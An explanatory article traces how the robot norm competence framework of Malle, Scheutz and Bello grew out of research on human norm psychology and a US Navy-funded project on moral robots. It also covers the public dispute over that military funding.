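# Origins of the robot norm competence framework in human norm psychology research

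## What norm competence is and which capacities it comprises

Robot norm competence is the set of capacities a robot needs to follow the norms of the people around it. The robot must be able to represent norms, learn them, reason with them, act on them and talk about them. The idea comes from robot ethics and the study of human-robot interaction. It took shape in the 2010s, much of it in research funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Bertram Malle, Paul Bello and Matthias Scheutz did the most to develop it. Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studies how people acquire norms and how they blame one another. Scheutz, a computer scientist, directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University. Bello, a cognitive scientist, was at the US Naval Research Laboratory when the three published their joint account of what such a robot would need, *Requirements for an Artificial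 Agent with Norm Competence* (2019).

### A robot in a library

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who enters a library for the first time. He sees several people reading and studying, and a few whispering. One person is eating in an armchair, although a sign prohibits food and drink. A youngster runs along the stacks and then sits down next to an adult. The newcomer could instead be a robot assistant, there to carry books for a reader.

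To represent the norms of the place, the robot must store the equivalent of "in a library, be quiet", "reading is fine here" and "no yelling", along with how firmly each one holds. To learn them, it must extract them from a messy scene, in which the sign conflicts with what the eater is doing and one running child is poor evidence that running is acceptable. To reason about them, it must work out what to do when several apply at once. In an example that Sarathy and colleagues also use, a phone rings and its owner knows that one should answer a call, that one must not talk on the phone in a library and that a brief whisper is all right, so she whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside in a normal voice. A robot that receives a call for its user would have to recognise that all three norms apply and find a course of action that respects them. To act on the norms, it must carry out that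 course in the middle of another task, by turning down the loudspeaker and driving to the door. To talk about them, it must explain to the reader why it left, apologise if it rang at full volume, or judge whether to mention the sign to the person who is eating.

A robot could have some of these capacities and lack others. If a librarian typed in a complete list of rules, the robot might behave perfectly on its first day but have no way to notice when the rules changed. If it were trained with rewards to keep its voice down, it would be quiet but unable to say why. Malle and colleagues raise this objection to most learning methods of their time, which produced agents that behaved in line with human patterns but stored no norms, and so could not recognise when two norms conflicted. Storing a norm also doesn't guarantee that a robot will act on it. In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015),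 a Robohub essay for general readers, Malle wrote that a robot could "abide by" norms, not just recognise them, once its network of norms was connected to its action system.

A recent experiment with language models tested learning a norm separately from following one. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a model as a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café on a grid, where everyone was subject to an arbitrary hidden norm about where to walk, how to queue or which seat to take. The newcomer had 200 steps to watch the others, and a red cross appeared on anyone who broke the norm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then completed a new task without breaking the norm in 44.0% of trials, compared with 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not having worked out the norm rather than from being unable to obey it. With artificial norms and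 a grid world, the experiment is limited evidence about robots in real cafés, but it does show that a model can often follow a norm it failed to learn by observation.

The wording of the list varies between publications. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) described a capacity to learn, represent, activate and apply norms, where activation means that a situation brings the relevant norms to mind. The 2019 paper lists "represent, learn, activate, update, and deploy", and mentions communication skills separately. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz give a parallel list for the wider notion of *moral competence*, with two constituents (norms and a moral vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). Talking about norms has a larger place in this list.

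### What counts as a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in some context, provided that enough members of the community actually follow the instruction and enough of them demand this of one another. "Action" here includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome. In the anonymised draft of the same paper, they explain that an instruction can also be a self-instruction, which moves a person to act without anyone having spoken.

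The first condition concerns a norm's *prevalence*, the share of the community that follows it. People also have beliefs about that share, which can be wrong. The paper reports rates from 94% down to 21% for the eight leading norms in various everyday scenes, but these rates are based on the norms participants stated when asked about the scenes. They seem to measure how far people agree on what the norms are, rather than how many people follow them.

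The second condition, *normative demand*, is how strongly members require one another to comply. English has words for different degrees of demand, from "suggested" to "required" for prescriptions and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently agreed on how such expressions rank. These degrees matter when norms conflict, because an agent that cannot satisfy every norm needs to know which violation is less serious.

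Demand and prevalence usually rise together, because people tend to obey what others insist on, but they can diverge. When a community's norms are changing, strong demand sometimes lingers after many people have stopped complying. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody insists on very strongly, if following it benefits them. The three authors admit that the exact relation is unknown and propose, as a first approximation, that demand is a linear function of prevalence and of other factors such as the severity of the consequences. This is a modelling convenience for which they offer no data. The definition also leaves open how many people are "enough". The library's food rule still exists if one reader brings a snack. But if most readers brought snacks and most of them still disapproved of doing so, the definition would not settle whether the library had a widely broken norm or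 no longer had one.

Norms also differ in *deontic type*, that is, in whether they prescribe an action, prohibit it or permit it. In the library, quiet is prescribed, yelling prohibited and reading permitted. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent can learn what to do from a prescription, but could know any number of prohibitions and still not know what to do, because each one only removes an option. Permission fits the definition of a norm less well than the other two types, because nobody in a library demands that visitors read, and it is hard to see what instruction the community is enforcing. One answer, which the 2020 paper takes from earlier proposals, is to treat the three types as regions of a single scale that runs from the strongest prohibitions to the strongest prescriptions, with permission in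 the middle, where the community demands neither the action nor its omission.

### Norms, preferences, habits, goals and values

The demand condition separates norms from other things that guide behaviour. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not require it of each other, so Malle and colleagues class it as a widespread preference. The condition also excludes goals, such as finding a particular book, and collective habits, such as walking upright, which practically everybody does because of human anatomy.

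People seem to distinguish what they want to do from what they are obliged to do without much trouble. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed participants pictures of everyday scenes and asked some what they were supposed to do there and others what they would want to do. The two groups' answers overlapped but were clearly distinguishable.

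This distinction is much harder for a machine that learns by watching, because a habit and a norm can look identical from outside. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in a small debating community. Its members shared their reasoning only with newcomers who followed an arbitrary rule of style, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". When the members also displayed quirks that nobody enforced, the models copied the quirks along with the rule. One model wrote out a "norm" that combined the single required symbol with an irrelevant second symbol and two irrelevant words. The models kept copying the quirks even when the researchers penalised it. In the terms of the 2019 definition, they had learned which behaviours were prevalent but not which ones the community demanded.

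Values are also less tied to context than norms. Fairness, freedom and dignity bear on many actions in many settings, while a norm tells people what to do in a particular kind of setting. For example, respect for other readers is a value, and lowering one's voice in a library is a norm that expresses it. The boundary is not always this clear, and papers on the framework have drawn it in different places. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) counted abstract values as the top layer of the norm system, above mid-level principles and concrete rules. The 2020 paper separates values from norms but still gives "showing respect" as an example of an abstract norm.

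### Why the definition leaves out sanctions

Malle and colleagues argue that a norm can exist even if violators never suffer for it, though some theorists disagree. The demand that people follow a norm often leads to criticism, isolation or punishment, but one can imagine a community in which some norm has never needed any of these and is still a norm. The norm of being quiet in a library can come close to this. In an example from Malle and colleagues' 2021 paper, a person alone behind a bookshelf keeps the noise down even though no one is there to object.

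In more recent work on language models, Li and colleagues instead define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Wynn and colleagues use the similar term "normative competence" for something narrower than norm competence, the ability to discern, from interaction alone, which norms a community enforces. Defining norms by sanctions has a practical advantage, because observers can see sanctions but not demand itself. But a community where everyone complies has no sanctions to observe, so Li and colleagues had to make sure that at least one simulated resident broke the norm in every learning episode. The 2019 definition can count a library where everyone obeys as having norms, but an observer then needs another way to find out what its members demand, such as asking them. Sanctions still serve as evidence in the framework, since a sharp rebuke suggests a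 strong norm.

### Having a norm in mind and complying with it

A norm is a fact about a community, and it can exist without a newcomer knowing about it. To have a *norm representation*, on the 2019 account, an individual must know that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other. *Norm compliance* also requires the individual to try to follow the instruction because of those two facts.

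This makes compliance a demanding notion. A robot that is silent in the library because its loudspeaker is broken is not complying with the norm of silence, and neither is a reader too absorbed in a book to speak. A robot that knows the rule and plays music anyway represents the norm but does not comply with it. Under a strict application of the account, a robot would also not be complying if it kept quiet only because a programmer had fixed its volume at a low level, even though no bystander could tell the difference. One could fairly ask whether bystanders should care. Malle and colleagues would answer that they will care as soon as the robot surprises them and they ask it for an explanation, or as soon as two norms conflict.

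### Competence instead of moral agency

Malle and Scheutz chose to ask about a robot's competences rather than whether it could be a moral agent, which is the question philosophers who write about machine ethics often ask. They define a competence as a capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks, and researchers can study these tasks one by one. They argue that the usual criteria for agency, which include consciousness, a soul and free will, create more conceptual problems than they resolve. The notion of a *moral* agent also conflates whether the robot can make decisions, whether it has mastered norms, and whether other people are justified in judging it.

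Malle and Scheutz rely on the ordinary meaning of free will. Research by Malle and the psychologist Andrew Monroe suggests that most people understand it as the ability to choose and to act on one's intentions without much obstruction. Malle and Scheutz argue that a robot displays this ability when it uses its knowledge of the world to steer its actions towards its goals, and that it does not need metaphysical freedom as well. The robot does need to be able to learn from blame. Blaming someone is meant to give that person a reason not to repeat the offence, so it is useless to blame a machine that cannot take the criticism into account in its next choice.

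Competence can also be partial, whereas agency tends to sound all-or-nothing. A robot might judge other people's conduct without being able to make moral decisions of its own, or do both but be unable to communicate about either. Each capacity can also come in degrees, as it does in children. This helps engineers, who can build a robot that handles the norms of a care home and add those of a kindergarten later.

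As the title of their 2015 paper indicates, Malle and Scheutz examine when people will *regard* robots as morally competent. They say that they are listing what ordinary people expect of one another, not determining what "true" moral competence is. A weakness of this approach is that a robot might satisfy the people around it just by giving a good impression. The paper also treats moral agency as something that people attribute. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations, if they see in it a system of norms and at least one other element of moral competence.

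Talk of partial competence also assumes that competence has parts. In an interview that Brown University (2014) published when the Navy funding began, Malle called it a grave mistake to look for a single "moral module" in the human brain or to try to build one into a robot. He expected a distributed network of processes for perception, norm representation, learning, decision-making and communication. Rejecting a single module does not show that these are the right parts. According to the 2019 paper, a robot's algorithms must be informed by how people represent, activate and learn norms, but the paper opens with the admission that no solid model of these processes existed. This raises the questions of where the division into capacities came from and what it assumes about the people on whom it is modelled.

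## What psychologists had said about norms in the mind before 2014

Malle and Scheutz based their account of the human norm system on a small literature. Their 2015 paper cites three works on how people hold norms in mind: a review of the origins of human cooperation by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Amrisha Vaish, a model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, and a book by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. The paper cites other scholars on moral judgment, including the legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

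### A store of norms and two mechanisms

Sripada and Stich's model comes closest to a list of parts that an engineer could build. Their chapter *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006) treats a norm as a rule that requires, permits or forbids actions, whether or not any law or institution backs it. They propose that people have two linked, innate mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for carrying them out.

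The acquisition mechanism detects cues in other people's behaviour that a norm exists, infers what the norm is, and passes it to the implementation mechanism. It starts early in childhood and runs automatically, so a child cannot help learning the local norms, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence. The implementation mechanism stores the rules in a "norm database", makes the person want to comply with them, detects violations, and makes the person want to punish violators. For example, a child on her first visits to a library would notice that adults whisper and that one of them glares at a noisy student. Without trying to, she would infer that people must be quiet there and store the rule. Later she would feel some pull to be quiet even when alone behind the shelves, and some annoyance at a man talking on his phone.

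Most of these parts have a counterpart in the robot framework: learning norms (the acquisition mechanism), representing them (the database), acting on them (the motivation to comply) and moral judgment (the detection of violations). The motivation to punish has no obvious counterpart. In one study that Sripada and Stich cite, viewers of films about wrongdoing preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered over one in which he felt remorse and became a better person. A robot that criticises people would need to recognise when criticism is due, but it would not need to want the offender to suffer.

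Sripada and Stich think the facts their model has to explain are well supported. All known societies have norms and punish violations, but the content of the norms varies widely. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado. Children seem to know distinctly normative rules by some point between ages three and five. Joseph Henrich and colleagues used economic games to study 15 small-scale societies and found that much of the variation in adults' norms of fairness and cooperation was already present at age nine.

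The strongest evidence on motivation also comes from games. In a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 money units and could keep them or invest them in a common project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 units for each unit invested. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the other three invested everything ended with 44. In one version, players could then pay one unit to take three units from someone else. The groups changed after every round and the players were anonymous, so nobody could profit later from punishing a free-rider. Even so, 84.3% of players punished at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so at least five times.

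Sripada and Stich conclude that people want to punish violations as an end in itself. The design rules out the hope of later gain as a motive, but players who had just lost out to a free-rider may have been angry about the money rather than the norm. Sripada and Stich also cite studies that address this objection, in which observers who had lost nothing still paid to punish.

Sripada and Stich call the two mechanisms a tentative hypothesis. Their main argument is that the facts would be hard to explain without innate mechanisms of this kind. Heyes (2023) has since challenged the view that the processes behind norms are inherited and specific to norms. In Sripada and Stich's diagrams, solid lines mark the links they consider well supported and dotted lines mark the speculative ones. They found good evidence that emotions, above all anger, drive the wish to punish. They were tempted to think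 that emotions also make people comply, but found no persuasive evidence for this.

They also leave open which cues start the acquisition mechanism. Punishment cannot be the only one, because children learn some rules before they see anyone break them. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards analysed records of children's everyday transgressions in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in New York State, and found that the children often received explicit instructions, commands and threats. If the adults around a child disagree, the child might copy the most prestigious person or the most common behaviour, but the best evidence for these biases comes from other kinds of cultural learning. An engineer could learn from the model what a learning component should produce, but not what input it needs.

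### Following a norm because others follow it

For Sripada and Stich, people comply with norms as ends in themselves. Bicchieri thinks that people follow a social norm on condition that others do so too. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, gives a formal definition. A rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R applies in S, and prefers to follow R there provided that two expectations hold:

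- *Empirical expectation:* enough people in P follow R in situations of type S.
- *Normative expectation:* enough people in P expect one to follow R in these situations. Some people also need to believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe the first expectation as a first-order belief about what people will do, and the second as a second-order belief about what people think one ought to do. A robot that represented norms this way would therefore need beliefs about people's beliefs as well as a record of their behaviour.

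Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm changes players' preferences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Players who care only about their own payoff do better by defecting, whatever the other player does. People who follow a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations are met, instead like mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then exploiting the other player, and being exploited least. They do best by matching the other player's choice. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

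On this account, a norm can exist even if an observer never sees anyone follow it. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and oblige them to return the favour. Their behaviour makes sense only if they recognised a norm of reciprocity and were trying not to trigger it. The definition that Malle and colleagues published in 2019 fits such a case less well, because it requires that enough group members actually follow the norm.

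Malle and colleagues otherwise require almost the same things of someone who complies with a norm as Bicchieri does, namely her two expectations and her conditional preference. The 2019 definition does not include Sripada and Stich's idea of compliance as an end in itself.

The experiments with games do not show which of these views of compliance is correct. Someone who cooperates in a single anonymous game may value fairness for its own sake, or may expect the other player to be fair. Bicchieri predicts that people who follow a norm conditionally will stop when they learn that others have stopped. Likewise, a library robot with purely conditional preferences would start playing music out loud once it believed that enough readers were doing so.

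Bicchieri's account also contains a forerunner of norm activation. She distinguishes a deliberate route to behaviour, in which people weigh the consequences, from a "heuristic" route. In the second, people compare a new situation with similar ones they remember, and this comparison calls up default rules, including norms. Experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues had already suggested that situational cues matter in this way. Bicchieri also ties norms to *scripts*, which are stored knowledge about how events such as a lecture or a restaurant meal usually go.

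Engineers have reason to be careful about copying Bicchieri's account directly. She calls her definition a "rational reconstruction", meaning that it makes the concept precise and yields testable predictions but does not describe what people actually believe or how they deliberate. She does intend the process of comparing situations to describe how people think, but she presents it as a conjecture.

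### Moral grammar

Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) compares moral judgment to language. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although most could not state the rule it breaks. Mikhail argues that people judge acts in a similar way, by applying unconscious rules to a structured description of what happened. He builds his formal model from deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), the philosophy of action and tort law.

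Mikhail's model first identifies the acts in a story and puts them in order. It then works out what caused what, which effects were good or bad, and which of them the agent intended as a goal or a means. Finally, it applies rules, such as a prohibition on intentional battery. In the trolley cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people accept diverting it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but reject pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, even though the number of deaths is the same. On his analysis, the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect, while the push is a battery used as a means of saving the five.

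This model is the most like a computer program of those discussed here. It could give a robot one part of moral judgment, the step from a description of an event to a verdict on whether the act was permissible. It could also help a robot reason about its own options before acting. Whether the model produces norms at all is disputed. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, a critique of the book, argues that Mikhail has not shown how the processes he describes generate an "ought" rather than a description of the act.

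The analogy with language also suggests how children might learn morality. In Noam Chomsky's account, children are born with general principles of language and a set of parameters, which the language around them sets. If morality worked like this, a child's culture would determine which of a limited set of possible moral systems the child learned. Sripada and Stich regard such constraints as possible, but they doubt that any particular norm is innate, because even the most widespread ones seem to have exceptions. The ban on sex between siblings is nearly universal, for instance, but brothers and sisters openly married each other in Roman Egypt. If there are innate limits on which norms people can learn, a robot built without them could acquire norms that no human community would have.

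### Emotion and reasoning in moral judgment

Mikhail and Haidt agree that most moral judgment is fast and that people have little insight into it, but disagree about what produces it. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier held that people move through stages of moral development by reasoning their way to less self-centred principles. In 2001 Haidt argued instead that people usually react to a case with feeling, which settles their judgment, and then look for reasons to justify it.

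Haidt's best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding". Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no bad consequences. The participants immediately said it was wrong. When the story ruled out their reasons, such as inbreeding or emotional harm, they stood by the judgment and said they could not explain it. This is good evidence that the reasons people give for a judgment are not always what produced it. It is weaker evidence that emotion produced the judgment, since people who applied an unconscious rule, as Mikhail proposes, would be equally unable to explain themselves.

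Thalia Wheatley and Haidt manipulated the emotion directly by hypnotising participants to feel disgust at a neutral word, "take" or "often". Participants then judged short stories with or without the word. They judged transgressions more harshly when the word was present, and a significant number found fault even with innocent behaviour. Disgust can therefore influence moral judgment, but the experiment does not show that most judgments depend on it. Joshua Greene, who studied moral judgment with brain imaging, suggested that there may be a second pathway, perhaps involving explicit reasoning, that does not need emotion. Marc Hauser, who developed an account of moral grammar close to Mikhail's, held that emotions follow from moral judgments rather than produce them.

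If feelings produce moral judgments, a robot without feelings could at best imitate the results. Malle and Scheutz concluded in 2015 that there was no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, and that emotion's exact role was unclear. It might signal that something important has happened, prompt a search for the cause, or bias people towards evidence that lets them blame someone. Malle's theory of blame, which he published with colleagues in 2014, stresses the information that people use, such as whether the agent caused the harm and did so intentionally. Malle and Scheutz argue that if a robot responds to the same information as people do, whether it feels anything matters little for the quality of its judgments. This could be true even if Haidt is right about people, because the claim is about what a robot needs to reach similar judgments.

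### Where communication came from

The capacities to learn, store and comply with norms thus had clear forerunners in Sripada and Stich's model, and Bicchieri added an account of how situations bring norms to mind. The capacity to talk about norms comes from different research. Voiklis and Malle distinguish two tools societies use to regulate behaviour. One is a network of rules, norms and values, for which they cite Sripada and Stich. The other is a set of practices for enforcing norms, such as blame, praise, apology and reconciliation, for which they cite Gün Semin and Antony Manstead's 1983 book on how people account for their conduct. The references in the 2015 paper follow the same division. Its passages on communication draw on studies of complaints, excuses and apologies, and on Malle's earlier research on how people explain behaviour. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014),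 Malle and Scheutz combined the two traditions in a single list, with communication as a separate component.

The division is not strict, because the norm models also involve speech. Edwards's records show adults teaching norms by telling children what to do, and Sripada and Stich count criticism and gossip among the punishments for violations. But their model does not explain how a speaker chooses between an excuse and a justification, or how severe a criticism should be. Haidt does discuss justification, but his account raises a problem for robot designers. If people often make up their reasons afterwards, a robot that imitated them closely would give plausible explanations that had little to do with why it acted.

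### Did earlier work leave out how people represent norms?

A repeated criticism in the robot papers is that psychologists had not worked out how people represent norms. Malle and Scheutz wrote in 2015 that the empirical literature gave little guidance on this, and by 2019 the criticism also covered how people activate and learn norms.

Sripada and Stich would largely have agreed, since they wrote in 2006 that the empirical study of the question had barely begun. Many researchers assumed that people store norms as something like sentences in deontic logic, but Sripada and Stich thought that people might instead store *exemplars*, concrete cases such as stealing from a church collection plate, and judge a new act by its similarity to them. Recent events could bring different exemplars to mind, which would explain why someone might judge the same act differently on two occasions. People might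 also use exemplars for quick judgments and general rules when they have time to think. The model does not specify which format people use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes a version of the diagram in which the entries in the norm database are labelled only r1, r2 and r3.

Bicchieri is more specific about when a norm comes to mind than about the form in which people store it. Mikhail is the main exception to the complaint because he specifies a format, down to the logical structure of rules and acts. But his rules mostly concern serious harm, and he tested them on short written stories, so they don't show how someone stores hundreds of minor norms for libraries, offices and restaurants, or retrieves the right ones on entering a room. The complaint is therefore fair about large networks of everyday norms, but too strong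 if it means that nobody had proposed a format for any moral rule.

Malle and Scheutz listed three properties of the human norm system, which they said were known from "reflection and limited research". Norms are specific to contexts, people update them continually, and they form flexible hierarchies in which concrete rules serve more abstract principles. Bicchieri's account supports the first property. She points out, for example, that the rules for fairly allocating donor organs differ from those for allocating university places. The second property is harder to reconcile with Sripada and Stich's suggestion that the mechanism for acquiring norms may shut down after adolescence, although they leave that question open. Their model also lacks the hierarchies of the third property, since its norm database is a plain list of rules.

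## How a US Navy project joined moral psychology to robotics, and how its list of capacities changed

On 24 October 2013 Paul Bello told European researchers that designers of intelligent machines needed the findings of moral psychology. He was a guest panellist at the fourth members' conference of EUCogIII, a network of researchers on artificial cognitive systems. At the time he directed computational cognitive science and AI at the Office of Naval Research, which funds scientific research for the US Navy, and he later wrote the 2019 paper on norm competence with Malle and Scheutz. *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* (2013), the network's page about the talk, includes tweets that listeners posted as he spoke.

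### Bello's research vision

In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, his slides for the talk, Bello called the existing attempts to make military machines behave well "point solutions". Engineers had formalised regulations, rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict so that a computer could apply them. Bello judged that none of these systems had anything like general moral competence or common sense. He wanted researchers to study and formalise the constituents of moral cognition, and he listed four: moral concepts, moral emotions, moral explanation, and moral reasoning and judgment. Findings from psychologists, neuroscientists and experimental philosophers would constrain the engineers' designs.

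Bello cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's new policy on autonomy in weapons, as his motive. But he said that the military had no foreseeable plan to take humans out of decisions about lethal force, and that targeting should not be the focus of the discussion. He was at least as interested in disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robots. He described his job as making autonomy "less dumb", especially where machines work closely with people.

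One slide showed a diagram, which he credited to Malle, connecting blame with beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations, negligence, and counterfactual reasoning about what someone could have done instead. According to EUCog, Bello thought machines needed a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices. This suited his programme, which already concentrated on how machines could work out what people believe and intend. He needed a psychologist for this because a robot could use the law of armed conflict to identify illegal acts, but not to predict whether a sailor whose way it had just blocked would think it careless.

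### The call for proposals

Bello's office had asked for research of this kind a year before the talk. The Office of Naval Research's call for fiscal year 2013, *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, listed 23 topics, mostly in physics, materials and biology. The last was "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", with Bello as its "topic chief". Universities had to send short white papers by 9 October 2012 and full proposals by 10 December. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, between the two deadlines, and the topic description does not mention it. The directive gave Bello a good argument for the research in 2013, but it probably did not prompt the call.

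The Navy's researchers wanted additions to *cognitive architectures*, which are computational theories of how the human mind represents and processes information. The additions had to support "commonsense moral cognition" and the explanation of moral decisions, especially when written norms such as the rules of warfare allow more than one course of action. Each team had to demonstrate its results. The suggested scenarios involved injured teammates, for instance when a robot helps people control damage aboard a ship or evacuate casualties from the front line.

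The suggested research areas included the influence of emotions on moral judgment, the role of beliefs about other people's mental states, reasoning about moral content, and explanations that refer to norms. The list was open-ended but did not mention learning. The Office of Naval Research was intensely interested in whether people would trust a machine more if it reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgment and explained itself in everyday terms, rather than relying on a strict utilitarian calculation or a fixed set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. Answering this required experiments on people, so psychology was part of the task from the beginning.

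### The team, the money and the plan

The winning project was "Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots". Tucker, in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, an article for the news site Defense One, put the grant at $7.5 million over five years. That average of $1.5 million a year was the most anticipated in the call for this topic. The award dates from 2014 but belongs to the 2013 competition, so it is not in the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* (2014), which lists the winners of the 2014 competition. In that later round, universities submitted 361 white papers and won 24 awards.

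Scheutz led the project from Tufts. His co-principal investigators were Malle at Brown and Selmer Bringsjord, who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The two consultants were Mikhail, the Georgetown legal scholar who had proposed the theory of moral grammar, and Joshua Knobe, a Yale philosopher who runs experiments on how people's moral views affect their judgments of cause and intention.

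Bello oversaw the award as programme officer, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014). He had already worked in the field, co-writing a 2006 paper with Bringsjord on using logic to engineer "ethically correct" robots. The Office of Naval Research also funded his 2019 paper with Malle and Scheutz, but through a separate grant.

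A Tufts press release of 9 May 2014, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), sets out the plan in four steps:

1. The team would isolate the essential elements of human moral competence through theory and experiments.
2. It would build formal models of human-level moral reasoning that researchers could verify.
3. It would implement the corresponding mechanisms in a robot architecture.
4. It would test how robots that face dilemmas, make decisions and explain them fare with people.

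The release illustrates the goal with a robot medic carrying urgently needed medication to a field hospital. On the way it meets a Marine with a fractured leg and has to decide whether to interrupt its mission. If it stops, it finds that he could die of internal bleeding unless it applies traction to the leg, which will cause him intense pain. It then has to decide whether it may hurt him for his own good. The medic would therefore need to override a plan while carrying it out, and Scheutz promised an architecture flexible enough to allow this.

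Malle was responsible for much of the research on people. In Kevin Stacey's interview for Brown, he said that his laboratory had searched thesauruses, everyday conversation and lists of basic English for moral words, and was beginning to formalise its theory of blame. Once a prototype existed, his group planned to ask people whether they trusted the robot's judgments, found its explanations convincing and would leave a loved one in its care.

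The team did not strictly follow this order. In 2014, when the human studies had barely begun, Scheutz and Malle reported in *Think and Do the Right Thing* that they had already started to change DIARC, the software architecture Scheutz's laboratory used to control robots. They had modified the component that carries out actions so that it checked each step against a list of impermissible ones. They admitted in the same paper that researchers neither understood nor agreed on what makes up human moral competence. So part of the robot architecture was based on general ideas about obligation and prohibition, not on results from the project's psychologists.

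### Bringsjord's layered logics

Bringsjord came to the project from formal logic. In his design, a robot's every decision would first go through a very fast ethical check. If the check found a problem, the robot would begin slower, deeper reasoning. The project's website, Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes this as a hierarchy of formal systems. The lowest level only flags ethically charged situations and is inspired by the software behind Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!*. The next combines deduction with analogy. The higher levels use more expressive logics that take longer to run. A language system would translate information from English speakers into these logics and turn the robot's proofs back into arguments that people could follow.

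Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, uses an example to explain why robots need higher-level reasoning. A robot is obliged to help all injured soldiers, but it finds two and has only one health pack. A program that simply looked for an action satisfying this obligation would find none and might do nothing. The robot must be able to reason that helping one soldier is better than helping neither.

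Rensselaer and Tufts issued nearly the same press release but described Bringsjord's difficulty differently. According to *Teaching robots right from wrong*, scientists had yet to establish what constitutes morality in humans, whereas Rensselaer wrote that they had yet to put *correct* moral reasoning into mathematical form. These are different goals because people often reason badly. A robot that closely matched human judgment would meet the first goal but could still fail to meet the second.

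At Rensselaer, Bringsjord planned to work with Mei Si, an expert on computational models of emotion, to express even feelings such as vengefulness in formal logic. Malle and Scheutz contributed more than Bringsjord to the list of capacities that became norm competence. Bringsjord's influence is clearest in the demand that a robot reason explicitly with norms and be able to justify the result.

### The dispute over military funding

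The grant drew criticism as soon as it became public. Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert and prominent critic of armed drones, told Tucker that he did not expect the project to produce a moral robot. He argued that morality requires an agent that understands others and knows what it means to suffer. In his view, a robot with built-in rules would not care about those rules and would only follow its designer's idea of ethics. He approved of the example of helping wounded soldiers, but would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons that decide by themselves to kill.

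Bello replied that even unarmed robots would face moral decisions. A rescue robot, for example, may have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. He also thought researchers were late, as Google's self-driving cars were already legal in several US states while people were still working out the ethical and legal implications. He did not want the military to be caught unprepared in the same way where lives were at stake. He mostly had rescue and medical uses in mind, but said he could not take robots in combat zones "completely off the table".

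Wendell Wallach, who chaired a study group on technology and ethics at Yale, distinguished *operational morality*, where designers foresee every situation and program a response to it, from *functional morality*, where a robot faces situations nobody predicted and has to do some ethical reasoning itself. He argued that researchers should find out how much of this reasoning robots could do, since people were putting them into less and less predictable settings. He added that a robot might even choose better than a person, because it could consider more courses of action. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech was convinced that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, partly because they would follow the rules of engagement strictly. Sharkey and Arkin debated the matter before the United Nations in the week of Tucker's article.

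Sharkey's point about suffering concerns moral agency, the question that Malle and Scheutz had chosen to set aside. They did offer an answer to it in their 2015 paper on when people will regard robots as morally competent. They argued that whether a robot reliably attends to people, gives their needs priority and helps them matters more than the internal structure that produces the behaviour. Sharkey could fairly say that such a robot still does not care. But the project's designers only needed it to handle certain tasks in ways that people accept.

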